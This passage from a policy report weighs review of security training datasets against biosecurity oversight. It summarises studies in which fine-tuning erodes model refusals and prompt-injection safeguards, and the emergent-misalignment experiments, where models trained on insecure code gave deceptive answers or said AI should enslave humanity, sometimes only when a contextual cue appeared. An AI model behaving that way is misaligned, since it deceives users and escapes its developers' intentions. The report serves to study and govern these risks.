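| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
| Llama 3 8B | Dolly | 12.75% | 79.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.75% | 26.75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 51.25% |

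Filtering helped in every case but never fully restored a model to its starting level. The same Alpaca records also did far more damage to Qwen 2.5 7B than to Llama 3 8B, so a dataset's danger depends partly on the model, and a reviewer cannot determine it from the records alone.

To find out why this happens, Zhang and colleagues compared the internal activity of Llama 3 8B when it accepted harmful requests and when it refused them. They used the difference as a measure of compliance, and built a similar measure of how the model represented harmful and harmless requests. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the model could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but its compliance had risen. The rise is plausible because nearly every record in an ordinary instruction dataset shows a request being fulfilled.

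Their filter uses this measure to score each record by how far its answer would push a particular model towards compliance. The researchers compared the filter with several other methods, including Llama Guard 3, which classifies text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard 3, the method most like a reviewer who reads for dangerous content, performed badly.

After training on the 1,000 Dolly records that Llama Guard ranked safest, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 55.25% of direct harmful requests. It complied with 40.75% after training on the 1,000 records ranked most dangerous, and with 21.5% after training on 1,000 random records. The "safest" records also produced a more compliant model than the "most dangerous" ones on a second test, but a less compliant one on a third, so Llama Guard's ranking was close to useless for predicting how training on the records would affect compliance. When DataShield ranked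 the records instead, the figures on the first test were 3.25% for the safest and 84.75% for the most dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues found that open-ended questions and long answers tended to do the most damage. The film reviews may have done so little because their answers are just labels. Step-by-step descriptions of attacks are long, so CyberLLMInstruct might have weakened refusals even if it had covered a harmless subject.

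The subject of the data can still matter. *SoK* (2025) describes an experiment that includes a comparison missing from the Kent team's. The researchers trained models on either toxic or harmless online comments, then checked the security of the code the models wrote. Both sets made the code less secure, but the toxic comments increased vulnerabilities by 34%, more than double the effect of the harmless ones. Without the harmless set, the researchers would have attributed the whole increase to toxicity.

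Because fine-tuning on harmless data can remove so many refusals, a committee should be careful about counting lost refusals as a gain for attackers. Someone who wants an open model that rarely refuses can get most of that effect by fine-tuning on Dolly, which is free and which no reviewer would restrict. Lost refusals are more likely to harm honest security teams that fine-tune a model for their analysts and do not realise how easy it has become to manipulate. Security data in particular could give attackers skill, which the Kent team's safety tests do not measure.

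Honest teams have a fairly good remedy. Alssum and colleagues mixed in safety examples, equal to 5% of the task data, during fine-tuning. In the most reliable version, called DER, they also penalised the model for drifting from its original responses to those examples. Compliance with harmful requests fell from 66.0% to 0.5% after the maths training, while the model's score on maths problems fell only from 24.8% to 22%. However, security analysts routinely send safe requests that sound harmful, and in the runs with 10% harmful data, the DER models refused between 8.9% and 16.1% of such requests, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning.

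### Rewording the records

The Kent team tried to solve the problem by changing the data. They trained Llama 3 8B on the records that DeepSeek-R1 had reworded to include warnings and defensive context. The table shows how often the model failed garak's tests.

| Risk | Tests | Original model | After the original records | After the reworded records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 5,425 | 8.6% | 63.2% | 4.5% |
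| Sensitive information disclosure | 370 | 15.4% | 55.6% | 11.8% |
| Data and model poisoning | 2,170 | 11.8% | 69.5% | 11.5% |
| Improper output handling | 1,280 | 8.4% | 48.5% | 4.7% |
| Excessive agency (acting beyond its role) | 60 | 12.8% | 61.8% | 9.3% |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 1,180 | 20.0% | 61.9% | 6.5% |
| Misinformation | 3,910 | 14.9% | 72.9% | 19.7% |

Rewording preserved safety in six of the seven categories, and in several of them the model ended up safer than before any security training. Some of these gains are tiny, such as about two tests out of 60 on excessive agency. The model remained worse than the original on misinformation.

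ElZemity and colleagues write that the approach also preserves the technical usefulness of the data, but they did not test the security knowledge of the model trained on reworded records. A model that had learned mostly to give warnings could score well in the table and still be of little use to an analyst. Running a knowledge test like CyberMetric on models trained on each version would help settle this.

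Rewording also does not stop a person from reading the attack steps, which the team deliberately kept. A hostile user could remove the warnings with another language model or use the original version. The method is best seen as protection for honest users, who have no reason to undo it.

### The insecure-code experiments

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning could damage more than a model's refusals. They trained models on programming help in which the answers contained security flaws. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) explains in its summary of the work that the users had not asked for these flaws. The trained models began to behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with programming, which the researchers called "emergent misalignment". A misaligned answer is one that conflicts with what the developer intended, such as one that gives dangerous advice or expresses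 a wish to dominate people.

The dataset had about 6,000 records. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reproduces one in which a user wants help finishing a script that fetches alerts from a web address. The answer includes a check meant to accept only the company's own addresses. But the pattern it uses is missing a backslash before a full stop, so the full stop matches any character. An attacker could register an address with a hyphen in place of the full stop and get past the check.

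A reviewer looking for malware or phishing would see a polite request and a helpful reply. Even an experienced programmer might miss the flaw in the code, and nothing about the flaw suggests that a model trained on thousands of such answers would start to say alarming things about humanity.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. A later version of the study appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia, a site from the journal's publisher, GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before the training and did so more than 80% of the time afterwards. On a selected set of unrelated questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, up from 0%. In some answers to philosophical questions, it suggested that AI should enslave humanity.

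### The same code, requested for teaching

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two comparison datasets, one of which contained secure code. Models trained on the secure code did not show the effect. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that the secure and insecure datasets had less than 5% of their requests in common. This weakens the comparison, because some of the difference in results could come from the requests.

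In the other, more informative comparison, the answers contained the same insecure code, but the users requested it for an educational purpose. This change removed most of the effect, so the code alone cannot explain the misalignment.

One explanation is that a model learns from the relationship between the request and the answer. In the original records, an assistant slips flaws into the work of a user who trusted it, while in the teaching records it provides what the user asked for. A replication, *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), offers suggestive evidence for this explanation, though it does not establish what the model learned. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o got worse on all six of the paper's tests, and the largest change, 23.1 percentage points, was on a test of deception.

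A purpose written into a record is poor evidence of what a future user will do, but it can greatly affect what a model learns. Raters using the content-based framework from Linder, Segal and colleagues ignore stated purposes, so they would tend to rate a record the same whether or not it states a teaching purpose. That makes sense if the worry is an attacker who copies the code, but it would miss the difference between models trained on the two versions.

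Suppose a well-meaning team cleans its dataset by cutting sentences such as "I need this for a security class" because they seem to be padding. The code stays the same, so a reviewer who compared the technical content of the two versions would find no change. Yet fine-tuning on the shorter version might produce a much worse model.

The Kent team's rewording and the teaching dataset both add an educational context. But Betley and colleagues changed the requests and kept the code. The Kent team reworded both the requests and the answers, so its safer model may have learned from the stated purpose, from thousands of cautious answers, or from both.

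### Replications and exceptions

Other researchers have reproduced the insecure-code result in some models but not in others. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, researchers trained a range of open models twice each, with different random starting conditions. Six models never showed the effect, and three showed it in only one of the two runs. Models that were better aligned at the start tended to deteriorate more, although the researchers caution that these models may be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

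Later results for the teaching comparison are also less clear than the first ones. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a 2025 study of open models by Dickson, in which well under 1% of answers were misaligned. Models trained on the teaching version did better than those trained on the ordinary insecure code, but significantly worse than models with no such training. In the 2026 paper's own experiments, neither version was consistently worse than the other. A stated purpose can therefore reduce the harm, but a reviewer should not assume that adding one will prevent it.

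Data that passes a safety screen can still do damage, as the Dolly records that Llama Guard ranked safest did. The effect of a harmful record may also depend on the data around it, so a committee should not assume that two datasets it approved separately will remain safe when someone mixes them.

### When a result should stop the work

Biologists also get dangerous results that nobody predicted. The 2024 guidance required a researcher to stop and report such results, and the 2026 ban covers them too.

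The duty to stop works because the researcher who must act on an unexpected result sees it in the laboratory. Someone compiling a security dataset sees no such result, because it appears only when someone trains a model on the data. If the dataset is already public, the person training the model may be a stranger who has no duty to report anything and no reason to look.

The closest equivalent is for the team to look for surprises before releasing the dataset, by training a test model on it and measuring the model. The committee would decide in advance which results require the team to stop and report, such as the model becoming noticeably better at exploiting software or starting to give misaligned answers to ordinary questions. Deciding in advance matters because a team that has spent a year on a dataset will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

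The Kent team did much of the necessary work when it trained and tested its seven models. Under a duty to halt, it would have reported the fall in all 70 safety scores to a committee while the files were still private. The committee might well have allowed publication, since the team was studying how safeguards fail, but it could have required the reworded version or a clear warning to anyone planning to train on the data.

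### Designing a test training

A useful test needs at least three models: the original, one trained on the security data, and one trained on harmless records of similar number and length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original complies with 10% of harmful requests, the harmless-data model with 60% and the security-data model with 75%. The calculation is:

Effect of fine-tuning on harmless data: 60% − 10% = 50 points

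Additional effect of the security content: 75% − 60% = 15 points

A committee that saw only the rise from 10% to 75% would attribute all 65 points to the security records. It might then reject the dataset, even though changing how people train on it would have prevented most of the damage.

The team should also measure the model's attack and defence skills, which refusal tests do not cover. A model that agrees to write an exploit may write one that does not work. Testing the model on realistic tasks before and after fine-tuning would give the committee some evidence about counterfactual gain, which it otherwise has to guess when it weighs benefits against risks.

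Too little data can make a harmful dataset look safe. For its main experiments, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* used only datasets with at least 4,000 examples, so that a weak result was less likely to come from too little training data. By that standard, the Kent team could test its zero-day category of 4,394 records separately, but its password, Internet of Things and injection categories would be too small.

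The computing costs are modest for small models. In the Kent team's tests with DeepEval, one pass took 33 to 95 minutes for an original model and 59 to 163 minutes for a fine-tuned one. One pass over all 14 models took about 19 hours, so five passes would take about 93 hours. At an assumed $2 an hour for a rented processor, five passes would cost less than $200, excluding the fine-tuning and the fees for the commercial models that wrote and judged the attacks.

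Staff time would cost much more, because somebody has to build the harmless comparison set, choose the tests, check a sample of the automatic judgements and investigate odd results. Tests of attack skill also need a safe place to run, such as a simulated network. A university group could probably afford the safety tests for every dataset it planned to release, but it might need outside help to measure attack skill.

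### What a good result can miss

A test on one model may not predict what happens to another. A team that trained only Llama 3 8B on Alpaca would have seen compliance rise to 23.75% and might have considered the data fairly safe, but Qwen 2.5 7B reached 61.75% after the same training. A team that looked for emergent misalignment in one of the six unaffected open models would have found none. Testing several models helps, but someone may train a much stronger model on the same files next year, and reviewers cannot test that model before it exists.

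Rare failures are also easy to miss. If a model gives no misaligned answers to *n* independent questions, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of misaligned answers is roughly 3 ÷ *n*. That limit is about 1% after 300 questions and about 0.1% after 3,000, and it applies only to questions like the ones in the test.

Some models behave badly only in particular contexts. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on insecure code with a teaching purpose. In one version of the experiment, they gave misaligned answers to 0.6% of standard test questions, which looks like a success. When the prompt included a cue that recalled the training data's educational setting, the rate rose to 7.3%, and it reached 25.2% on a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world.

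The result appeared when Claude wrote the training answers, but when GPT-4.1 wrote them, the rate with the cue was only 0.05%. A reviewer who read both sets of answers would have had little reason to predict this difference.

For a security dataset, the cue for misbehaviour might be something analysts type every day, such as a request to explain a piece of malware for a training course. Some test questions should therefore imitate the style and setting of the training records. A team that used only standard questions could miss misbehaviour that its own users would soon encounter.

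Finally, hostile users can change the team's training recipe by training for longer, adding their own records or leaving out the safety examples. The team can test some of these variations, starting with the easiest and most obvious, but not all of them. Tests on a trained model also cannot reveal the danger from someone who copies a working exploit straight out of the file without training a model, so the committee still has to read the records.

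## Review at the funding stage and at later checkpoints

A security team that tests its data on models before release, and reports what goes wrong, does so voluntarily unless someone can require it to. In the life sciences, the funder usually has that power. Few virologists who want to alter a dangerous virus can pay for staff, animals and a secure laboratory without a grant. If the funder refuses, the altered virus usually isn't created, and nobody has to guard it or decide whether to publish the method.

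The funder can do this even where no law forbids the experiment. Most US rules on laboratory safety and misuse lack the force of law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). Agencies make them binding by writing them into grants and contracts. The main exception is the select agent programme, which carries legal penalties but covers only certain organisms and toxins.

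A funder can also act quickly. On 7 May 2025, two days after the executive order on dangerous gain-of-function research, NIH announced that it would stop accepting applications for such work. It also planned to suspend funding for ongoing projects, according to NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025).

### The 2026 procedure

Every proposal for federal life-sciences money needs a written attestation from the researcher. In most cases, the researcher will presumably attest that the work falls outside both the banned and the borderline categories. An official at the institution then certifies that the application is accurate and truthful. The funding agency reviews the attestation for every proposal it is considering and must identify risky projects that the researcher and the institution missed.

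Projects that might lead to a dangerous outcome go to the independent third-party review body. The United States Government wants the body's recommendation within 90 days of receiving the documents, "to the extent practicable", or within 30 days in urgent cases. If the agency then funds the project, the institutional review entity checks at least once a year that the researcher is following the risk mitigation plan. A researcher who finds at any point that the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and tell the agency within 24 hours.

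The panel can audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year. If it audited that many, chosen at random, a researcher who made one false attestation a year for four years would have a 68% chance of being audited at least once (1 − 0.75⁴). The panel has no duty to audit any, so the real chance could be much lower.

The penalties are heavy enough that even a small chance of incurring them matters. An agency can revoke a grant immediately and bar the researcher or institution from federal life-sciences money for up to five years. Recipients must also confirm in each award that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay. This wording comes from the False Claims Act, under which anyone who knowingly obtains federal money with a false statement can owe three times the government's loss.

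An honest researcher can still face the five-year ban, because it also covers failure to recognise and report dangerous results that nobody expected. Nextgov reports that NIH director Jay Bhattacharya has described accountability for researchers, institutions and funders as one of the policy's three principles. The threat of a ban gives a cautious researcher a reason to declare borderline work, but the prospect of a three-month review is a reason not to.

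### Which deadlines have passed

The policy set three deadlines, which the table counts from its date of 20 July 2026.

| Deadline | What is due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 (90 days) | Agencies set up the review panel | Passed, with completion unconfirmed |
| 17 November 2026 (120 days) | Agencies issue guidance, and officials publish lists of foreign entities of concern | Passed, with completion unconfirmed |
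| 16 January 2027 (180 days) | Institutions set up committees and training, and agencies add the new terms to awards | Not yet due |

There is little public evidence that agencies met the first two deadlines. NIH promised guidance within the 120 days in its *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, includes no such guidance. Its last entry is from 16 November, a day before the deadline, so the list does not show that NIH missed it. NIH's undated web page *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* describes flagged projects as still paused.

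The deadline for guidance is also not firm, because one part of the policy gives agencies 120 days and another gives them 180. An agency that missed the November deadline could cite the January one. The White House also has to clear every agency's plan, which may cause delays.

### How earlier reviews worked

The new panel follows an earlier review process at the US health department. From 2017, the department's agencies had to refer a proposal for extra review if it was "reasonably anticipated" to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. By January 2023, the department had reviewed three proposals, all referred by NIH, according to The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*.

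That count came from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) reported that the department had given agencies no standard for interpreting "reasonably anticipated", so they could apply the words differently and the department could not be sure it was seeing every proposal it should. GAO recommended writing a standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* notes that GAO also wanted the department to tell researchers and the public more about who took part in the reviews and what expertise they had. In a separate report published at about the same time, the health department's inspector general called on NIH to improve its oversight. *GAO Finds Gaps in Framework for Pathogen Research* (Fera, 2023) covered both reports.

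That month, the biosecurity board found a different gap in the 2017 rules, which covered pathogens likely to be both "highly" transmissible and "highly" virulent. In its draft report, the board warned that this emphasis could lead reviewers to overlook some research, and it wanted the definition to include only moderately transmissible pathogens as well, according to the Washington Examiner's *Advisers call for greater NIH oversight of pathogens including coronavirus*. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) welcomed many of the board's proposals but was "seriously concerned" that the draft left out several of the most important changes the centre had suggested the previous July.

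The system can reasonably be defended, even though three referrals in about five years suggests that it missed some proposals. Few laboratories want to make a pandemic pathogen more dangerous, and the 2017 rules were meant for those few. Some researchers may have redesigned or dropped a project to avoid the review, and a count of referrals would not include them. Reviewers should also be slow to give up the benefits of this research. GAO credits work of this type with helping to develop influenza vaccines.

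The count cannot show which explanation is right. An auditor would have to sample the proposals that agencies did not refer and ask experts whether the agencies should have referred them. The 2026 audits of negative attestations could do this if the panel uses its power and publishes the results.

The government has dealt with some of the criticism. The 2024 policy defined "reasonably anticipated" 16 months after GAO's report, and the 2026 policy requires the panel to name its members and publish an annual report. The panel's independence is more doubtful. GAO says an overseer should be structurally separate from those it oversees, but the agencies whose proposals the panel reviews also set it up, and government officials will sit on it.

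### What institutions made of the rules

Review depends heavily on the people who apply the rules at universities. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports on two days of discussion in October 2024 among 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. The participants supported the aims of the 2024 policy but found the text long, repetitive and vague. One said that the people responsible "literally don't know how to apply this". Another worried that two institutions would interpret the same rules very differently.

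Participants also complained that the policy brought extra work without funding, and that agencies had not explained what they expected from a risk mitigation plan or an inspection. Because the rules covered only federally funded research, participants feared that risky work would move to places with less oversight.

The organisers invited the participants, and the workshop took place seven months before the policy was due to take effect, so these are informed predictions rather than a record of failures. But as SEJ noted, the 2026 policy has drawn similar complaints about vague wording.

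Gillum and colleagues also cite earlier research on laboratory safety, which found that high-status senior scientists often resist safety requirements and that researchers may disregard rules they consider impractical. This is awkward for a procedure that starts with the senior scientist's own judgement. An institution's certifying official may also have to challenge a professor who brings in a large share of its grants.

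### The bird flu papers

The dispute over H5N1 bird flu shows what happens when nobody raises the problem until publication. In 2011, two teams with NIH funding made forms of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier led the team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the one at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

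Fouchier's team made a few chosen genetic changes to H5N1, then passed the virus from one ferret to the next until it could spread without direct contact. Kawaoka's team put an altered H5N1 gene into the influenza virus that had caused the 2009 pandemic. Both teams wanted to know whether H5N1, which rarely passed between people, could evolve to spread easily among them. The answer could help health officials recognise dangerous changes in wild viruses, but the methods could also help someone make a dangerous virus.

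The teams had submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature* before the biosecurity board considered them. By then, the viruses existed, the journals' reviewers had read the methods, and Fouchier had described the work at a scientific conference. When the board advised cutting details from the papers, it was trying to limit the spread of information that a number of people already had. Both papers appeared in revised form in 2012, after the board dropped its objection.

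An earlier review could probably have caught this, because the teams were looking for transmissibility. A funder that treated a stated hypothesis as an expected result, as the 2024 guidance later did, would have sent the proposals to a committee before the ferret experiments began. The committee might still have approved the work, but it could have settled the safety conditions and the publication plan in advance.

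The 2026 policy still leaves publication mostly to the journals, so the government is relying on the earlier checks to work. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for borderline research, and authors have to describe their precautions only if a journal asks.

### What a proposal for a security dataset could disclose

Funding-stage review suits projects whose danger is visible in their aims. A security dataset is harder to judge at that stage because its danger lies largely in records that do not exist yet. The Kent team's account of how it built CyberLLMInstruct lets us separate what a proposal could have disclosed from what reviewers could learn only from the finished files.

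| Stage | What a proposal could have disclosed | What only the finished work could show |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Gathering sources | The kinds of source, such as the CVE catalogue and contest exercises | The particular exploits and reports the team found |
| 2. Removing irrelevant text | Who would do it and by what rule | What was left |
| 3. Making instruction-response pairs | The format | Whether the answers contained working code |
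| 4. Sorting into categories | The types of attack | How many records each type had |
| 5. Checking by hand | That one person would read random samples | Errors in the records nobody read |
| 6. "Security alignment" | The plan to add adversarial prompts | The prompts |
| 7. Polishing with AI models | The models and their instructions | What the models added or removed |
| 8. Packaging and release | Who would get the files | Which flaws were still unpatched on release day |

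The sixth and eighth rows would have been the most useful to a funder. A plan to add prompts that test a model's safeguards to their limits, followed by a public release, is a clear reason to ask questions, and the funder could have asked for the prompts to stay private. The funder would also have learned from the fifth row that nobody planned to read most of the records.

The third row shows the most serious gap. The team's descriptions conflict on whether the dataset contains working code, and a promise in a proposal to include only pseudo-code would give little assurance unless somebody checked the files. A funder also could not have learned from the proposal how far the trained models' safety scores would fall, although the team's interest in model safety would have been a sign that they needed measuring.

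Review can also be too slow. A team can compile a dataset in a few weeks if its sources are already public. A 90-day review could take longer than the work, and some of the unpatched flaws would have patches by the time the panel replied. An annual check like the one the 2026 policy requires might come months after the files went online.

A funder could approve the project in two steps. It could judge the aims, sources and release plan at the start, then hold back part of the grant until a reviewer had read the finished dataset and seen the results of a test training run. The second review would take place closer to the time the danger arises, and the team would still have a financial reason to cooperate.

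### Datasets without a grant

The two-step review works only if there is a grant. Britain's research council funded the Kent team, but companies, students and volunteers can make similar datasets without outside money.

Refusing a grant may not stop anyone from building a dataset like CyberLLMInstruct, because the cost is low. Suppose each of its 54,928 records were 500 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that AI companies charge for) and a commercial model cost $10 per million tokens. Regenerating the whole dataset would take about 27 million tokens and cost roughly $275. Staff time would cost more, but a student could do the work for a dissertation, or a volunteer could do it in the evenings.

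Biology has a smaller version of this problem. The Congressional Research Service notes that federal policies generally do not cover privately funded research. The 2026 policy goes somewhat further than its predecessors by requiring any institution that receives federal life-sciences money to look for risky projects that others have paid for and report them to its main federal funder once a year. An institution with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures.

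A university could copy the first of these rules by reviewing every security dataset its staff and students plan to release, whoever paid for it. This would cover the dissertation but not the volunteer or the company. The workshop participants' fear that risky work would move elsewhere applies even more strongly to data, because the author can publish from a personal account without finding another laboratory.

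### Checks on the finished text

Several other organisations can look at a dataset once it exists, although none of them aims to do a dual-use review. They differ in what they see and what they can do about it.

| Checkpoint | What it can see | What it can do | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference ethics review | The paper, and the dataset if the authors supply it | Ask for changes or reject the paper | Anyone who does not submit a paper |
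| Code host, such as GitHub | The files, usually after a complaint | Restrict or remove them | People who already have a copy or use another host |
| Dataset host, such as Hugging Face | The files and, if access is restricted, who asks for them | Remove the files, or let the owner refuse a user | The same people, and users who give false details |
| Fine-tuning service | The training file and the model it produces | Refuse the job or block the model | Anyone who trains an open model |

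Conferences have the best reviewers for this work, since a security conference can call on people who know how useful an exploit is. At NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, ordinary reviewers can flag a paper for separate ethics reviewers. USENIX Security, a major computer-security conference, has required authors to discuss the ethics of their work since 2025. It also expects them to share their data and code by default so that others can check the results. A cautious author may therefore have to argue for withholding the riskiest records.

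The conference's main weakness is that its review comes late, as the biosecurity board's did in 2011. Computing researchers often post a paper online months before a conference publishes it, as the Kent team did. A reviewer who objects after a dataset is public can deny the authors a publication, which matters to academics, but cannot recall the files.

In March 2021, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, removed a researcher's demonstration of how to exploit flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software. Many organisations had not yet installed the patches. Security researchers objected to the removal, partly because Microsoft owns GitHub. That June, GitHub adopted its current rules, which explicitly allow dual-use security content, including exploits and malware posted for research. The rules ban using the site in direct support of unlawful attacks, for example to deliver malware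 to victims or to control infected machines.

GitHub kept this structure in later versions of its rules. By 2025, it reserved the right to restrict dual-use content in rare cases of very widespread abuse, usually by requiring people to log in, with removal as a last resort. These rules are designed to interrupt an attack that is already happening, so they would catch very few training datasets. Someone who downloads 13,000 phishing records and trains a model at home does not use GitHub to attack anyone. A dual-use review tries to prevent that kind of later misuse.

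Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models and datasets, lets an owner put a dataset behind a gate. Users then have to log in and share their username and email address with the owner, who can also require them to answer questions or wait for approval. Because the dataset's author runs the gate, it adds caution only where the author is already cautious. An owner can also approve every request automatically, which records who asked for access but keeps nobody out. Hugging Face can remove files that break its rules, but it hosts hundreds of thousands of datasets, too many for experts to read them all.

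Companies that fine-tune models for customers are better placed to review a dataset than any of these. A customer must hand over the whole training file, and the company keeps the trained model on its own computers, so it can inspect the data, test the model and cut off access later. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo to customers in 2023, it said it would screen their training data with automated moderation tools.

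The company may see the file and still not recognise the danger. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on thousands of coding answers with hidden flaws. Because OpenAI does not release that model's weights, they had to use its fine-tuning service, whose checks evidently let the data through. The company could do better by testing each finished model for unexpected behaviour, although that costs more than scanning a file and can also fail.

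If a fine-tuning company turns a customer away, the customer can still download an open model and train it privately. All seven models the Kent team trained were open, so the work did not depend on any such company's approval.

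## How a text dataset differs from a laboratory protocol

Anyone with a computer can download a security dataset and an open model and start using them, while someone who downloads a method for altering a virus still needs the virus, a laboratory and the skill to keep cells alive. The US government wrote its dual-use rules with laboratory work in mind, so some of their safeguards do nothing when applied to a dataset.

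Someone must carry out a protocol's instructions in a laboratory, whereas a computer can use a dataset directly, by running an exploit or training a model. Some security records are closer to protocols. For example, a description of how to talk a receptionist into revealing a password has no effect until somebody makes the phone call. Written protocols and datasets are equally easy to email, and neither can be taken back afterwards.

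### The differences, one by one

The last column shows whether each difference makes the case for control stronger or weaker for a security dataset than for a protocol.

| Feature | Laboratory protocol | Security text dataset | Case for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Materials and equipment | An organism or synthetic DNA, chemicals, incubators | A computer, perhaps a rented processor | Stronger |
| Hands-on skill | Often decides whether the method works | Software can supply much of it | Stronger |
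| Accidental release | A microbe can infect people although nobody meant harm | Somebody has to choose to misuse the text | Weaker |
| Copying and recall | The text copies freely, but people have to grow and move the organism | Everything needed copies at once | Stronger, but harder to enforce |
| Small edits | Someone has to do an experiment to learn what an edit does | Someone can run edited code and see | Stronger |
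| Speed from text to harm | Weeks or months | Minutes for an exploit, hours or days for a trained model | Stronger |
| Countermeasures | A vaccine takes months or years to develop and make | A patch can go worldwide in a day | Weaker |
| Already public | Many methods, but fewer of the newest measurements | Most of the source material | Weaker |

The most important difference is probably that a text dataset has no physical stage where a government can put a check. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes DNA synthesis, which turns a sequence on a screen into a molecule, as the natural place for a safeguard. A White House policy of 5 November 2026 strengthened that safeguard by requiring anyone with federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers that check both the customer and the sequence (Congressional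 Research Service, *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, 2026). A government can therefore tolerate some dangerous biological text in public and rely on a later check. It has no equivalent check on an exploit, which can be built without ordering any parts.

DNA screeners have largely looked for sequences that resemble known hazards, and Chan and colleagues warn that AI can redesign a known hazard so that it no longer looks like one. A filter that searches a dataset for known malware can miss rewritten malware for the same reason.

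A dataset's clearest advantage over a laboratory protocol is that nobody falls ill from handling it. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes laboratory accidents as frequent but usually less serious than deliberate misuse. A team can also expose a dataset by accident, for instance by setting a folder to "public". But much of the effort in biology goes into preventing infections and escapes, and a security committee could direct that effort towards misuse instead.

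Small edits are harder to judge in a text dataset than in a laboratory protocol. A few genetic changes can let a virus infect a new host, but researchers must grow and test the virus to be sure. Someone who changes a line of an exploit can find out in seconds whether it still works, then try again. Edits can also help defenders, as when a teacher replaces the harmful part of an exploit with code that only displays a message, so that students can study the break-in. A skilled attacker could put the harmful part back, but a beginner might struggle.

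Countermeasures can be distributed faster in software than in biology. Scientists shared the first genome of the COVID-19 virus on 10 January 2020, and even with exceptional effort, the first fully tested vaccines did not reach the public until December. A software company can distribute a patch the day it finishes writing it. This advantage is smaller in practice because customers install patches late and no patch exists for phishing.

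### Skill that a text does not carry

Tacit knowledge is skill that people pick up by doing a job and find hard to write down, such as telling at a glance whether cells are healthy. Biosecurity experts often cite it to explain why publishing a method has not led more people to make weapons.

In 2001 al-Qaeda's deputy leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, started an anthrax weapons programme after reading Western biomedical literature, according to *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND. The group copied methods from journals including *Science*, assembled a basic high-containment laboratory and began growing the bacterium, but it never produced the weapon it wanted.

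RAND's paper uses the story to show the danger of unrestricted publication, and the articles seem to have given al-Qaeda the idea and a place to start. The group's failure suggests that the articles were not enough, but it does not prove that a lack of tacit knowledge was the cause, because the war in Afghanistan disrupted al-Qaeda from October 2001.

In its report on a biosecurity workshop, CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, states that the near absence of biological attacks "has no good explanation", because technical barriers "seem low". The taboo against such weapons may be stronger than people assume, or attackers may expect more from explosives and chemicals. If so, lack of skill does less to explain why biological attacks are rare than experts often claim.

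The best experimental evidence comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them access to leading AI models and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Everyone then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a type not known to cause disease.

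The participants got goals but no instructions. They had to work out a method, choose the right supplies from a list that included useless ones, and learn to use the equipment on their own. The main test was whether they completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing the virus.

| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three main tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
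| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, but the AI group got further through the work, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. It also finished the cell task about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no benefit.

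Both groups of participants rated YouTube as the most useful resource, above any single AI model. This fits the idea that some skills are hard to put into words, perhaps because a video can show how to move a pipette without contaminating the cells. The models also often recommended incorrect DNA sequences and supplies, and a beginner had little chance of noticing.

The trial is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but there were so few successes that they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more. On the other hand, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find.

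The cell-growing result also undermines part of the theory. The researchers had expected the task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the internet-only group succeeded, so some tacit knowledge can evidently be learned online.

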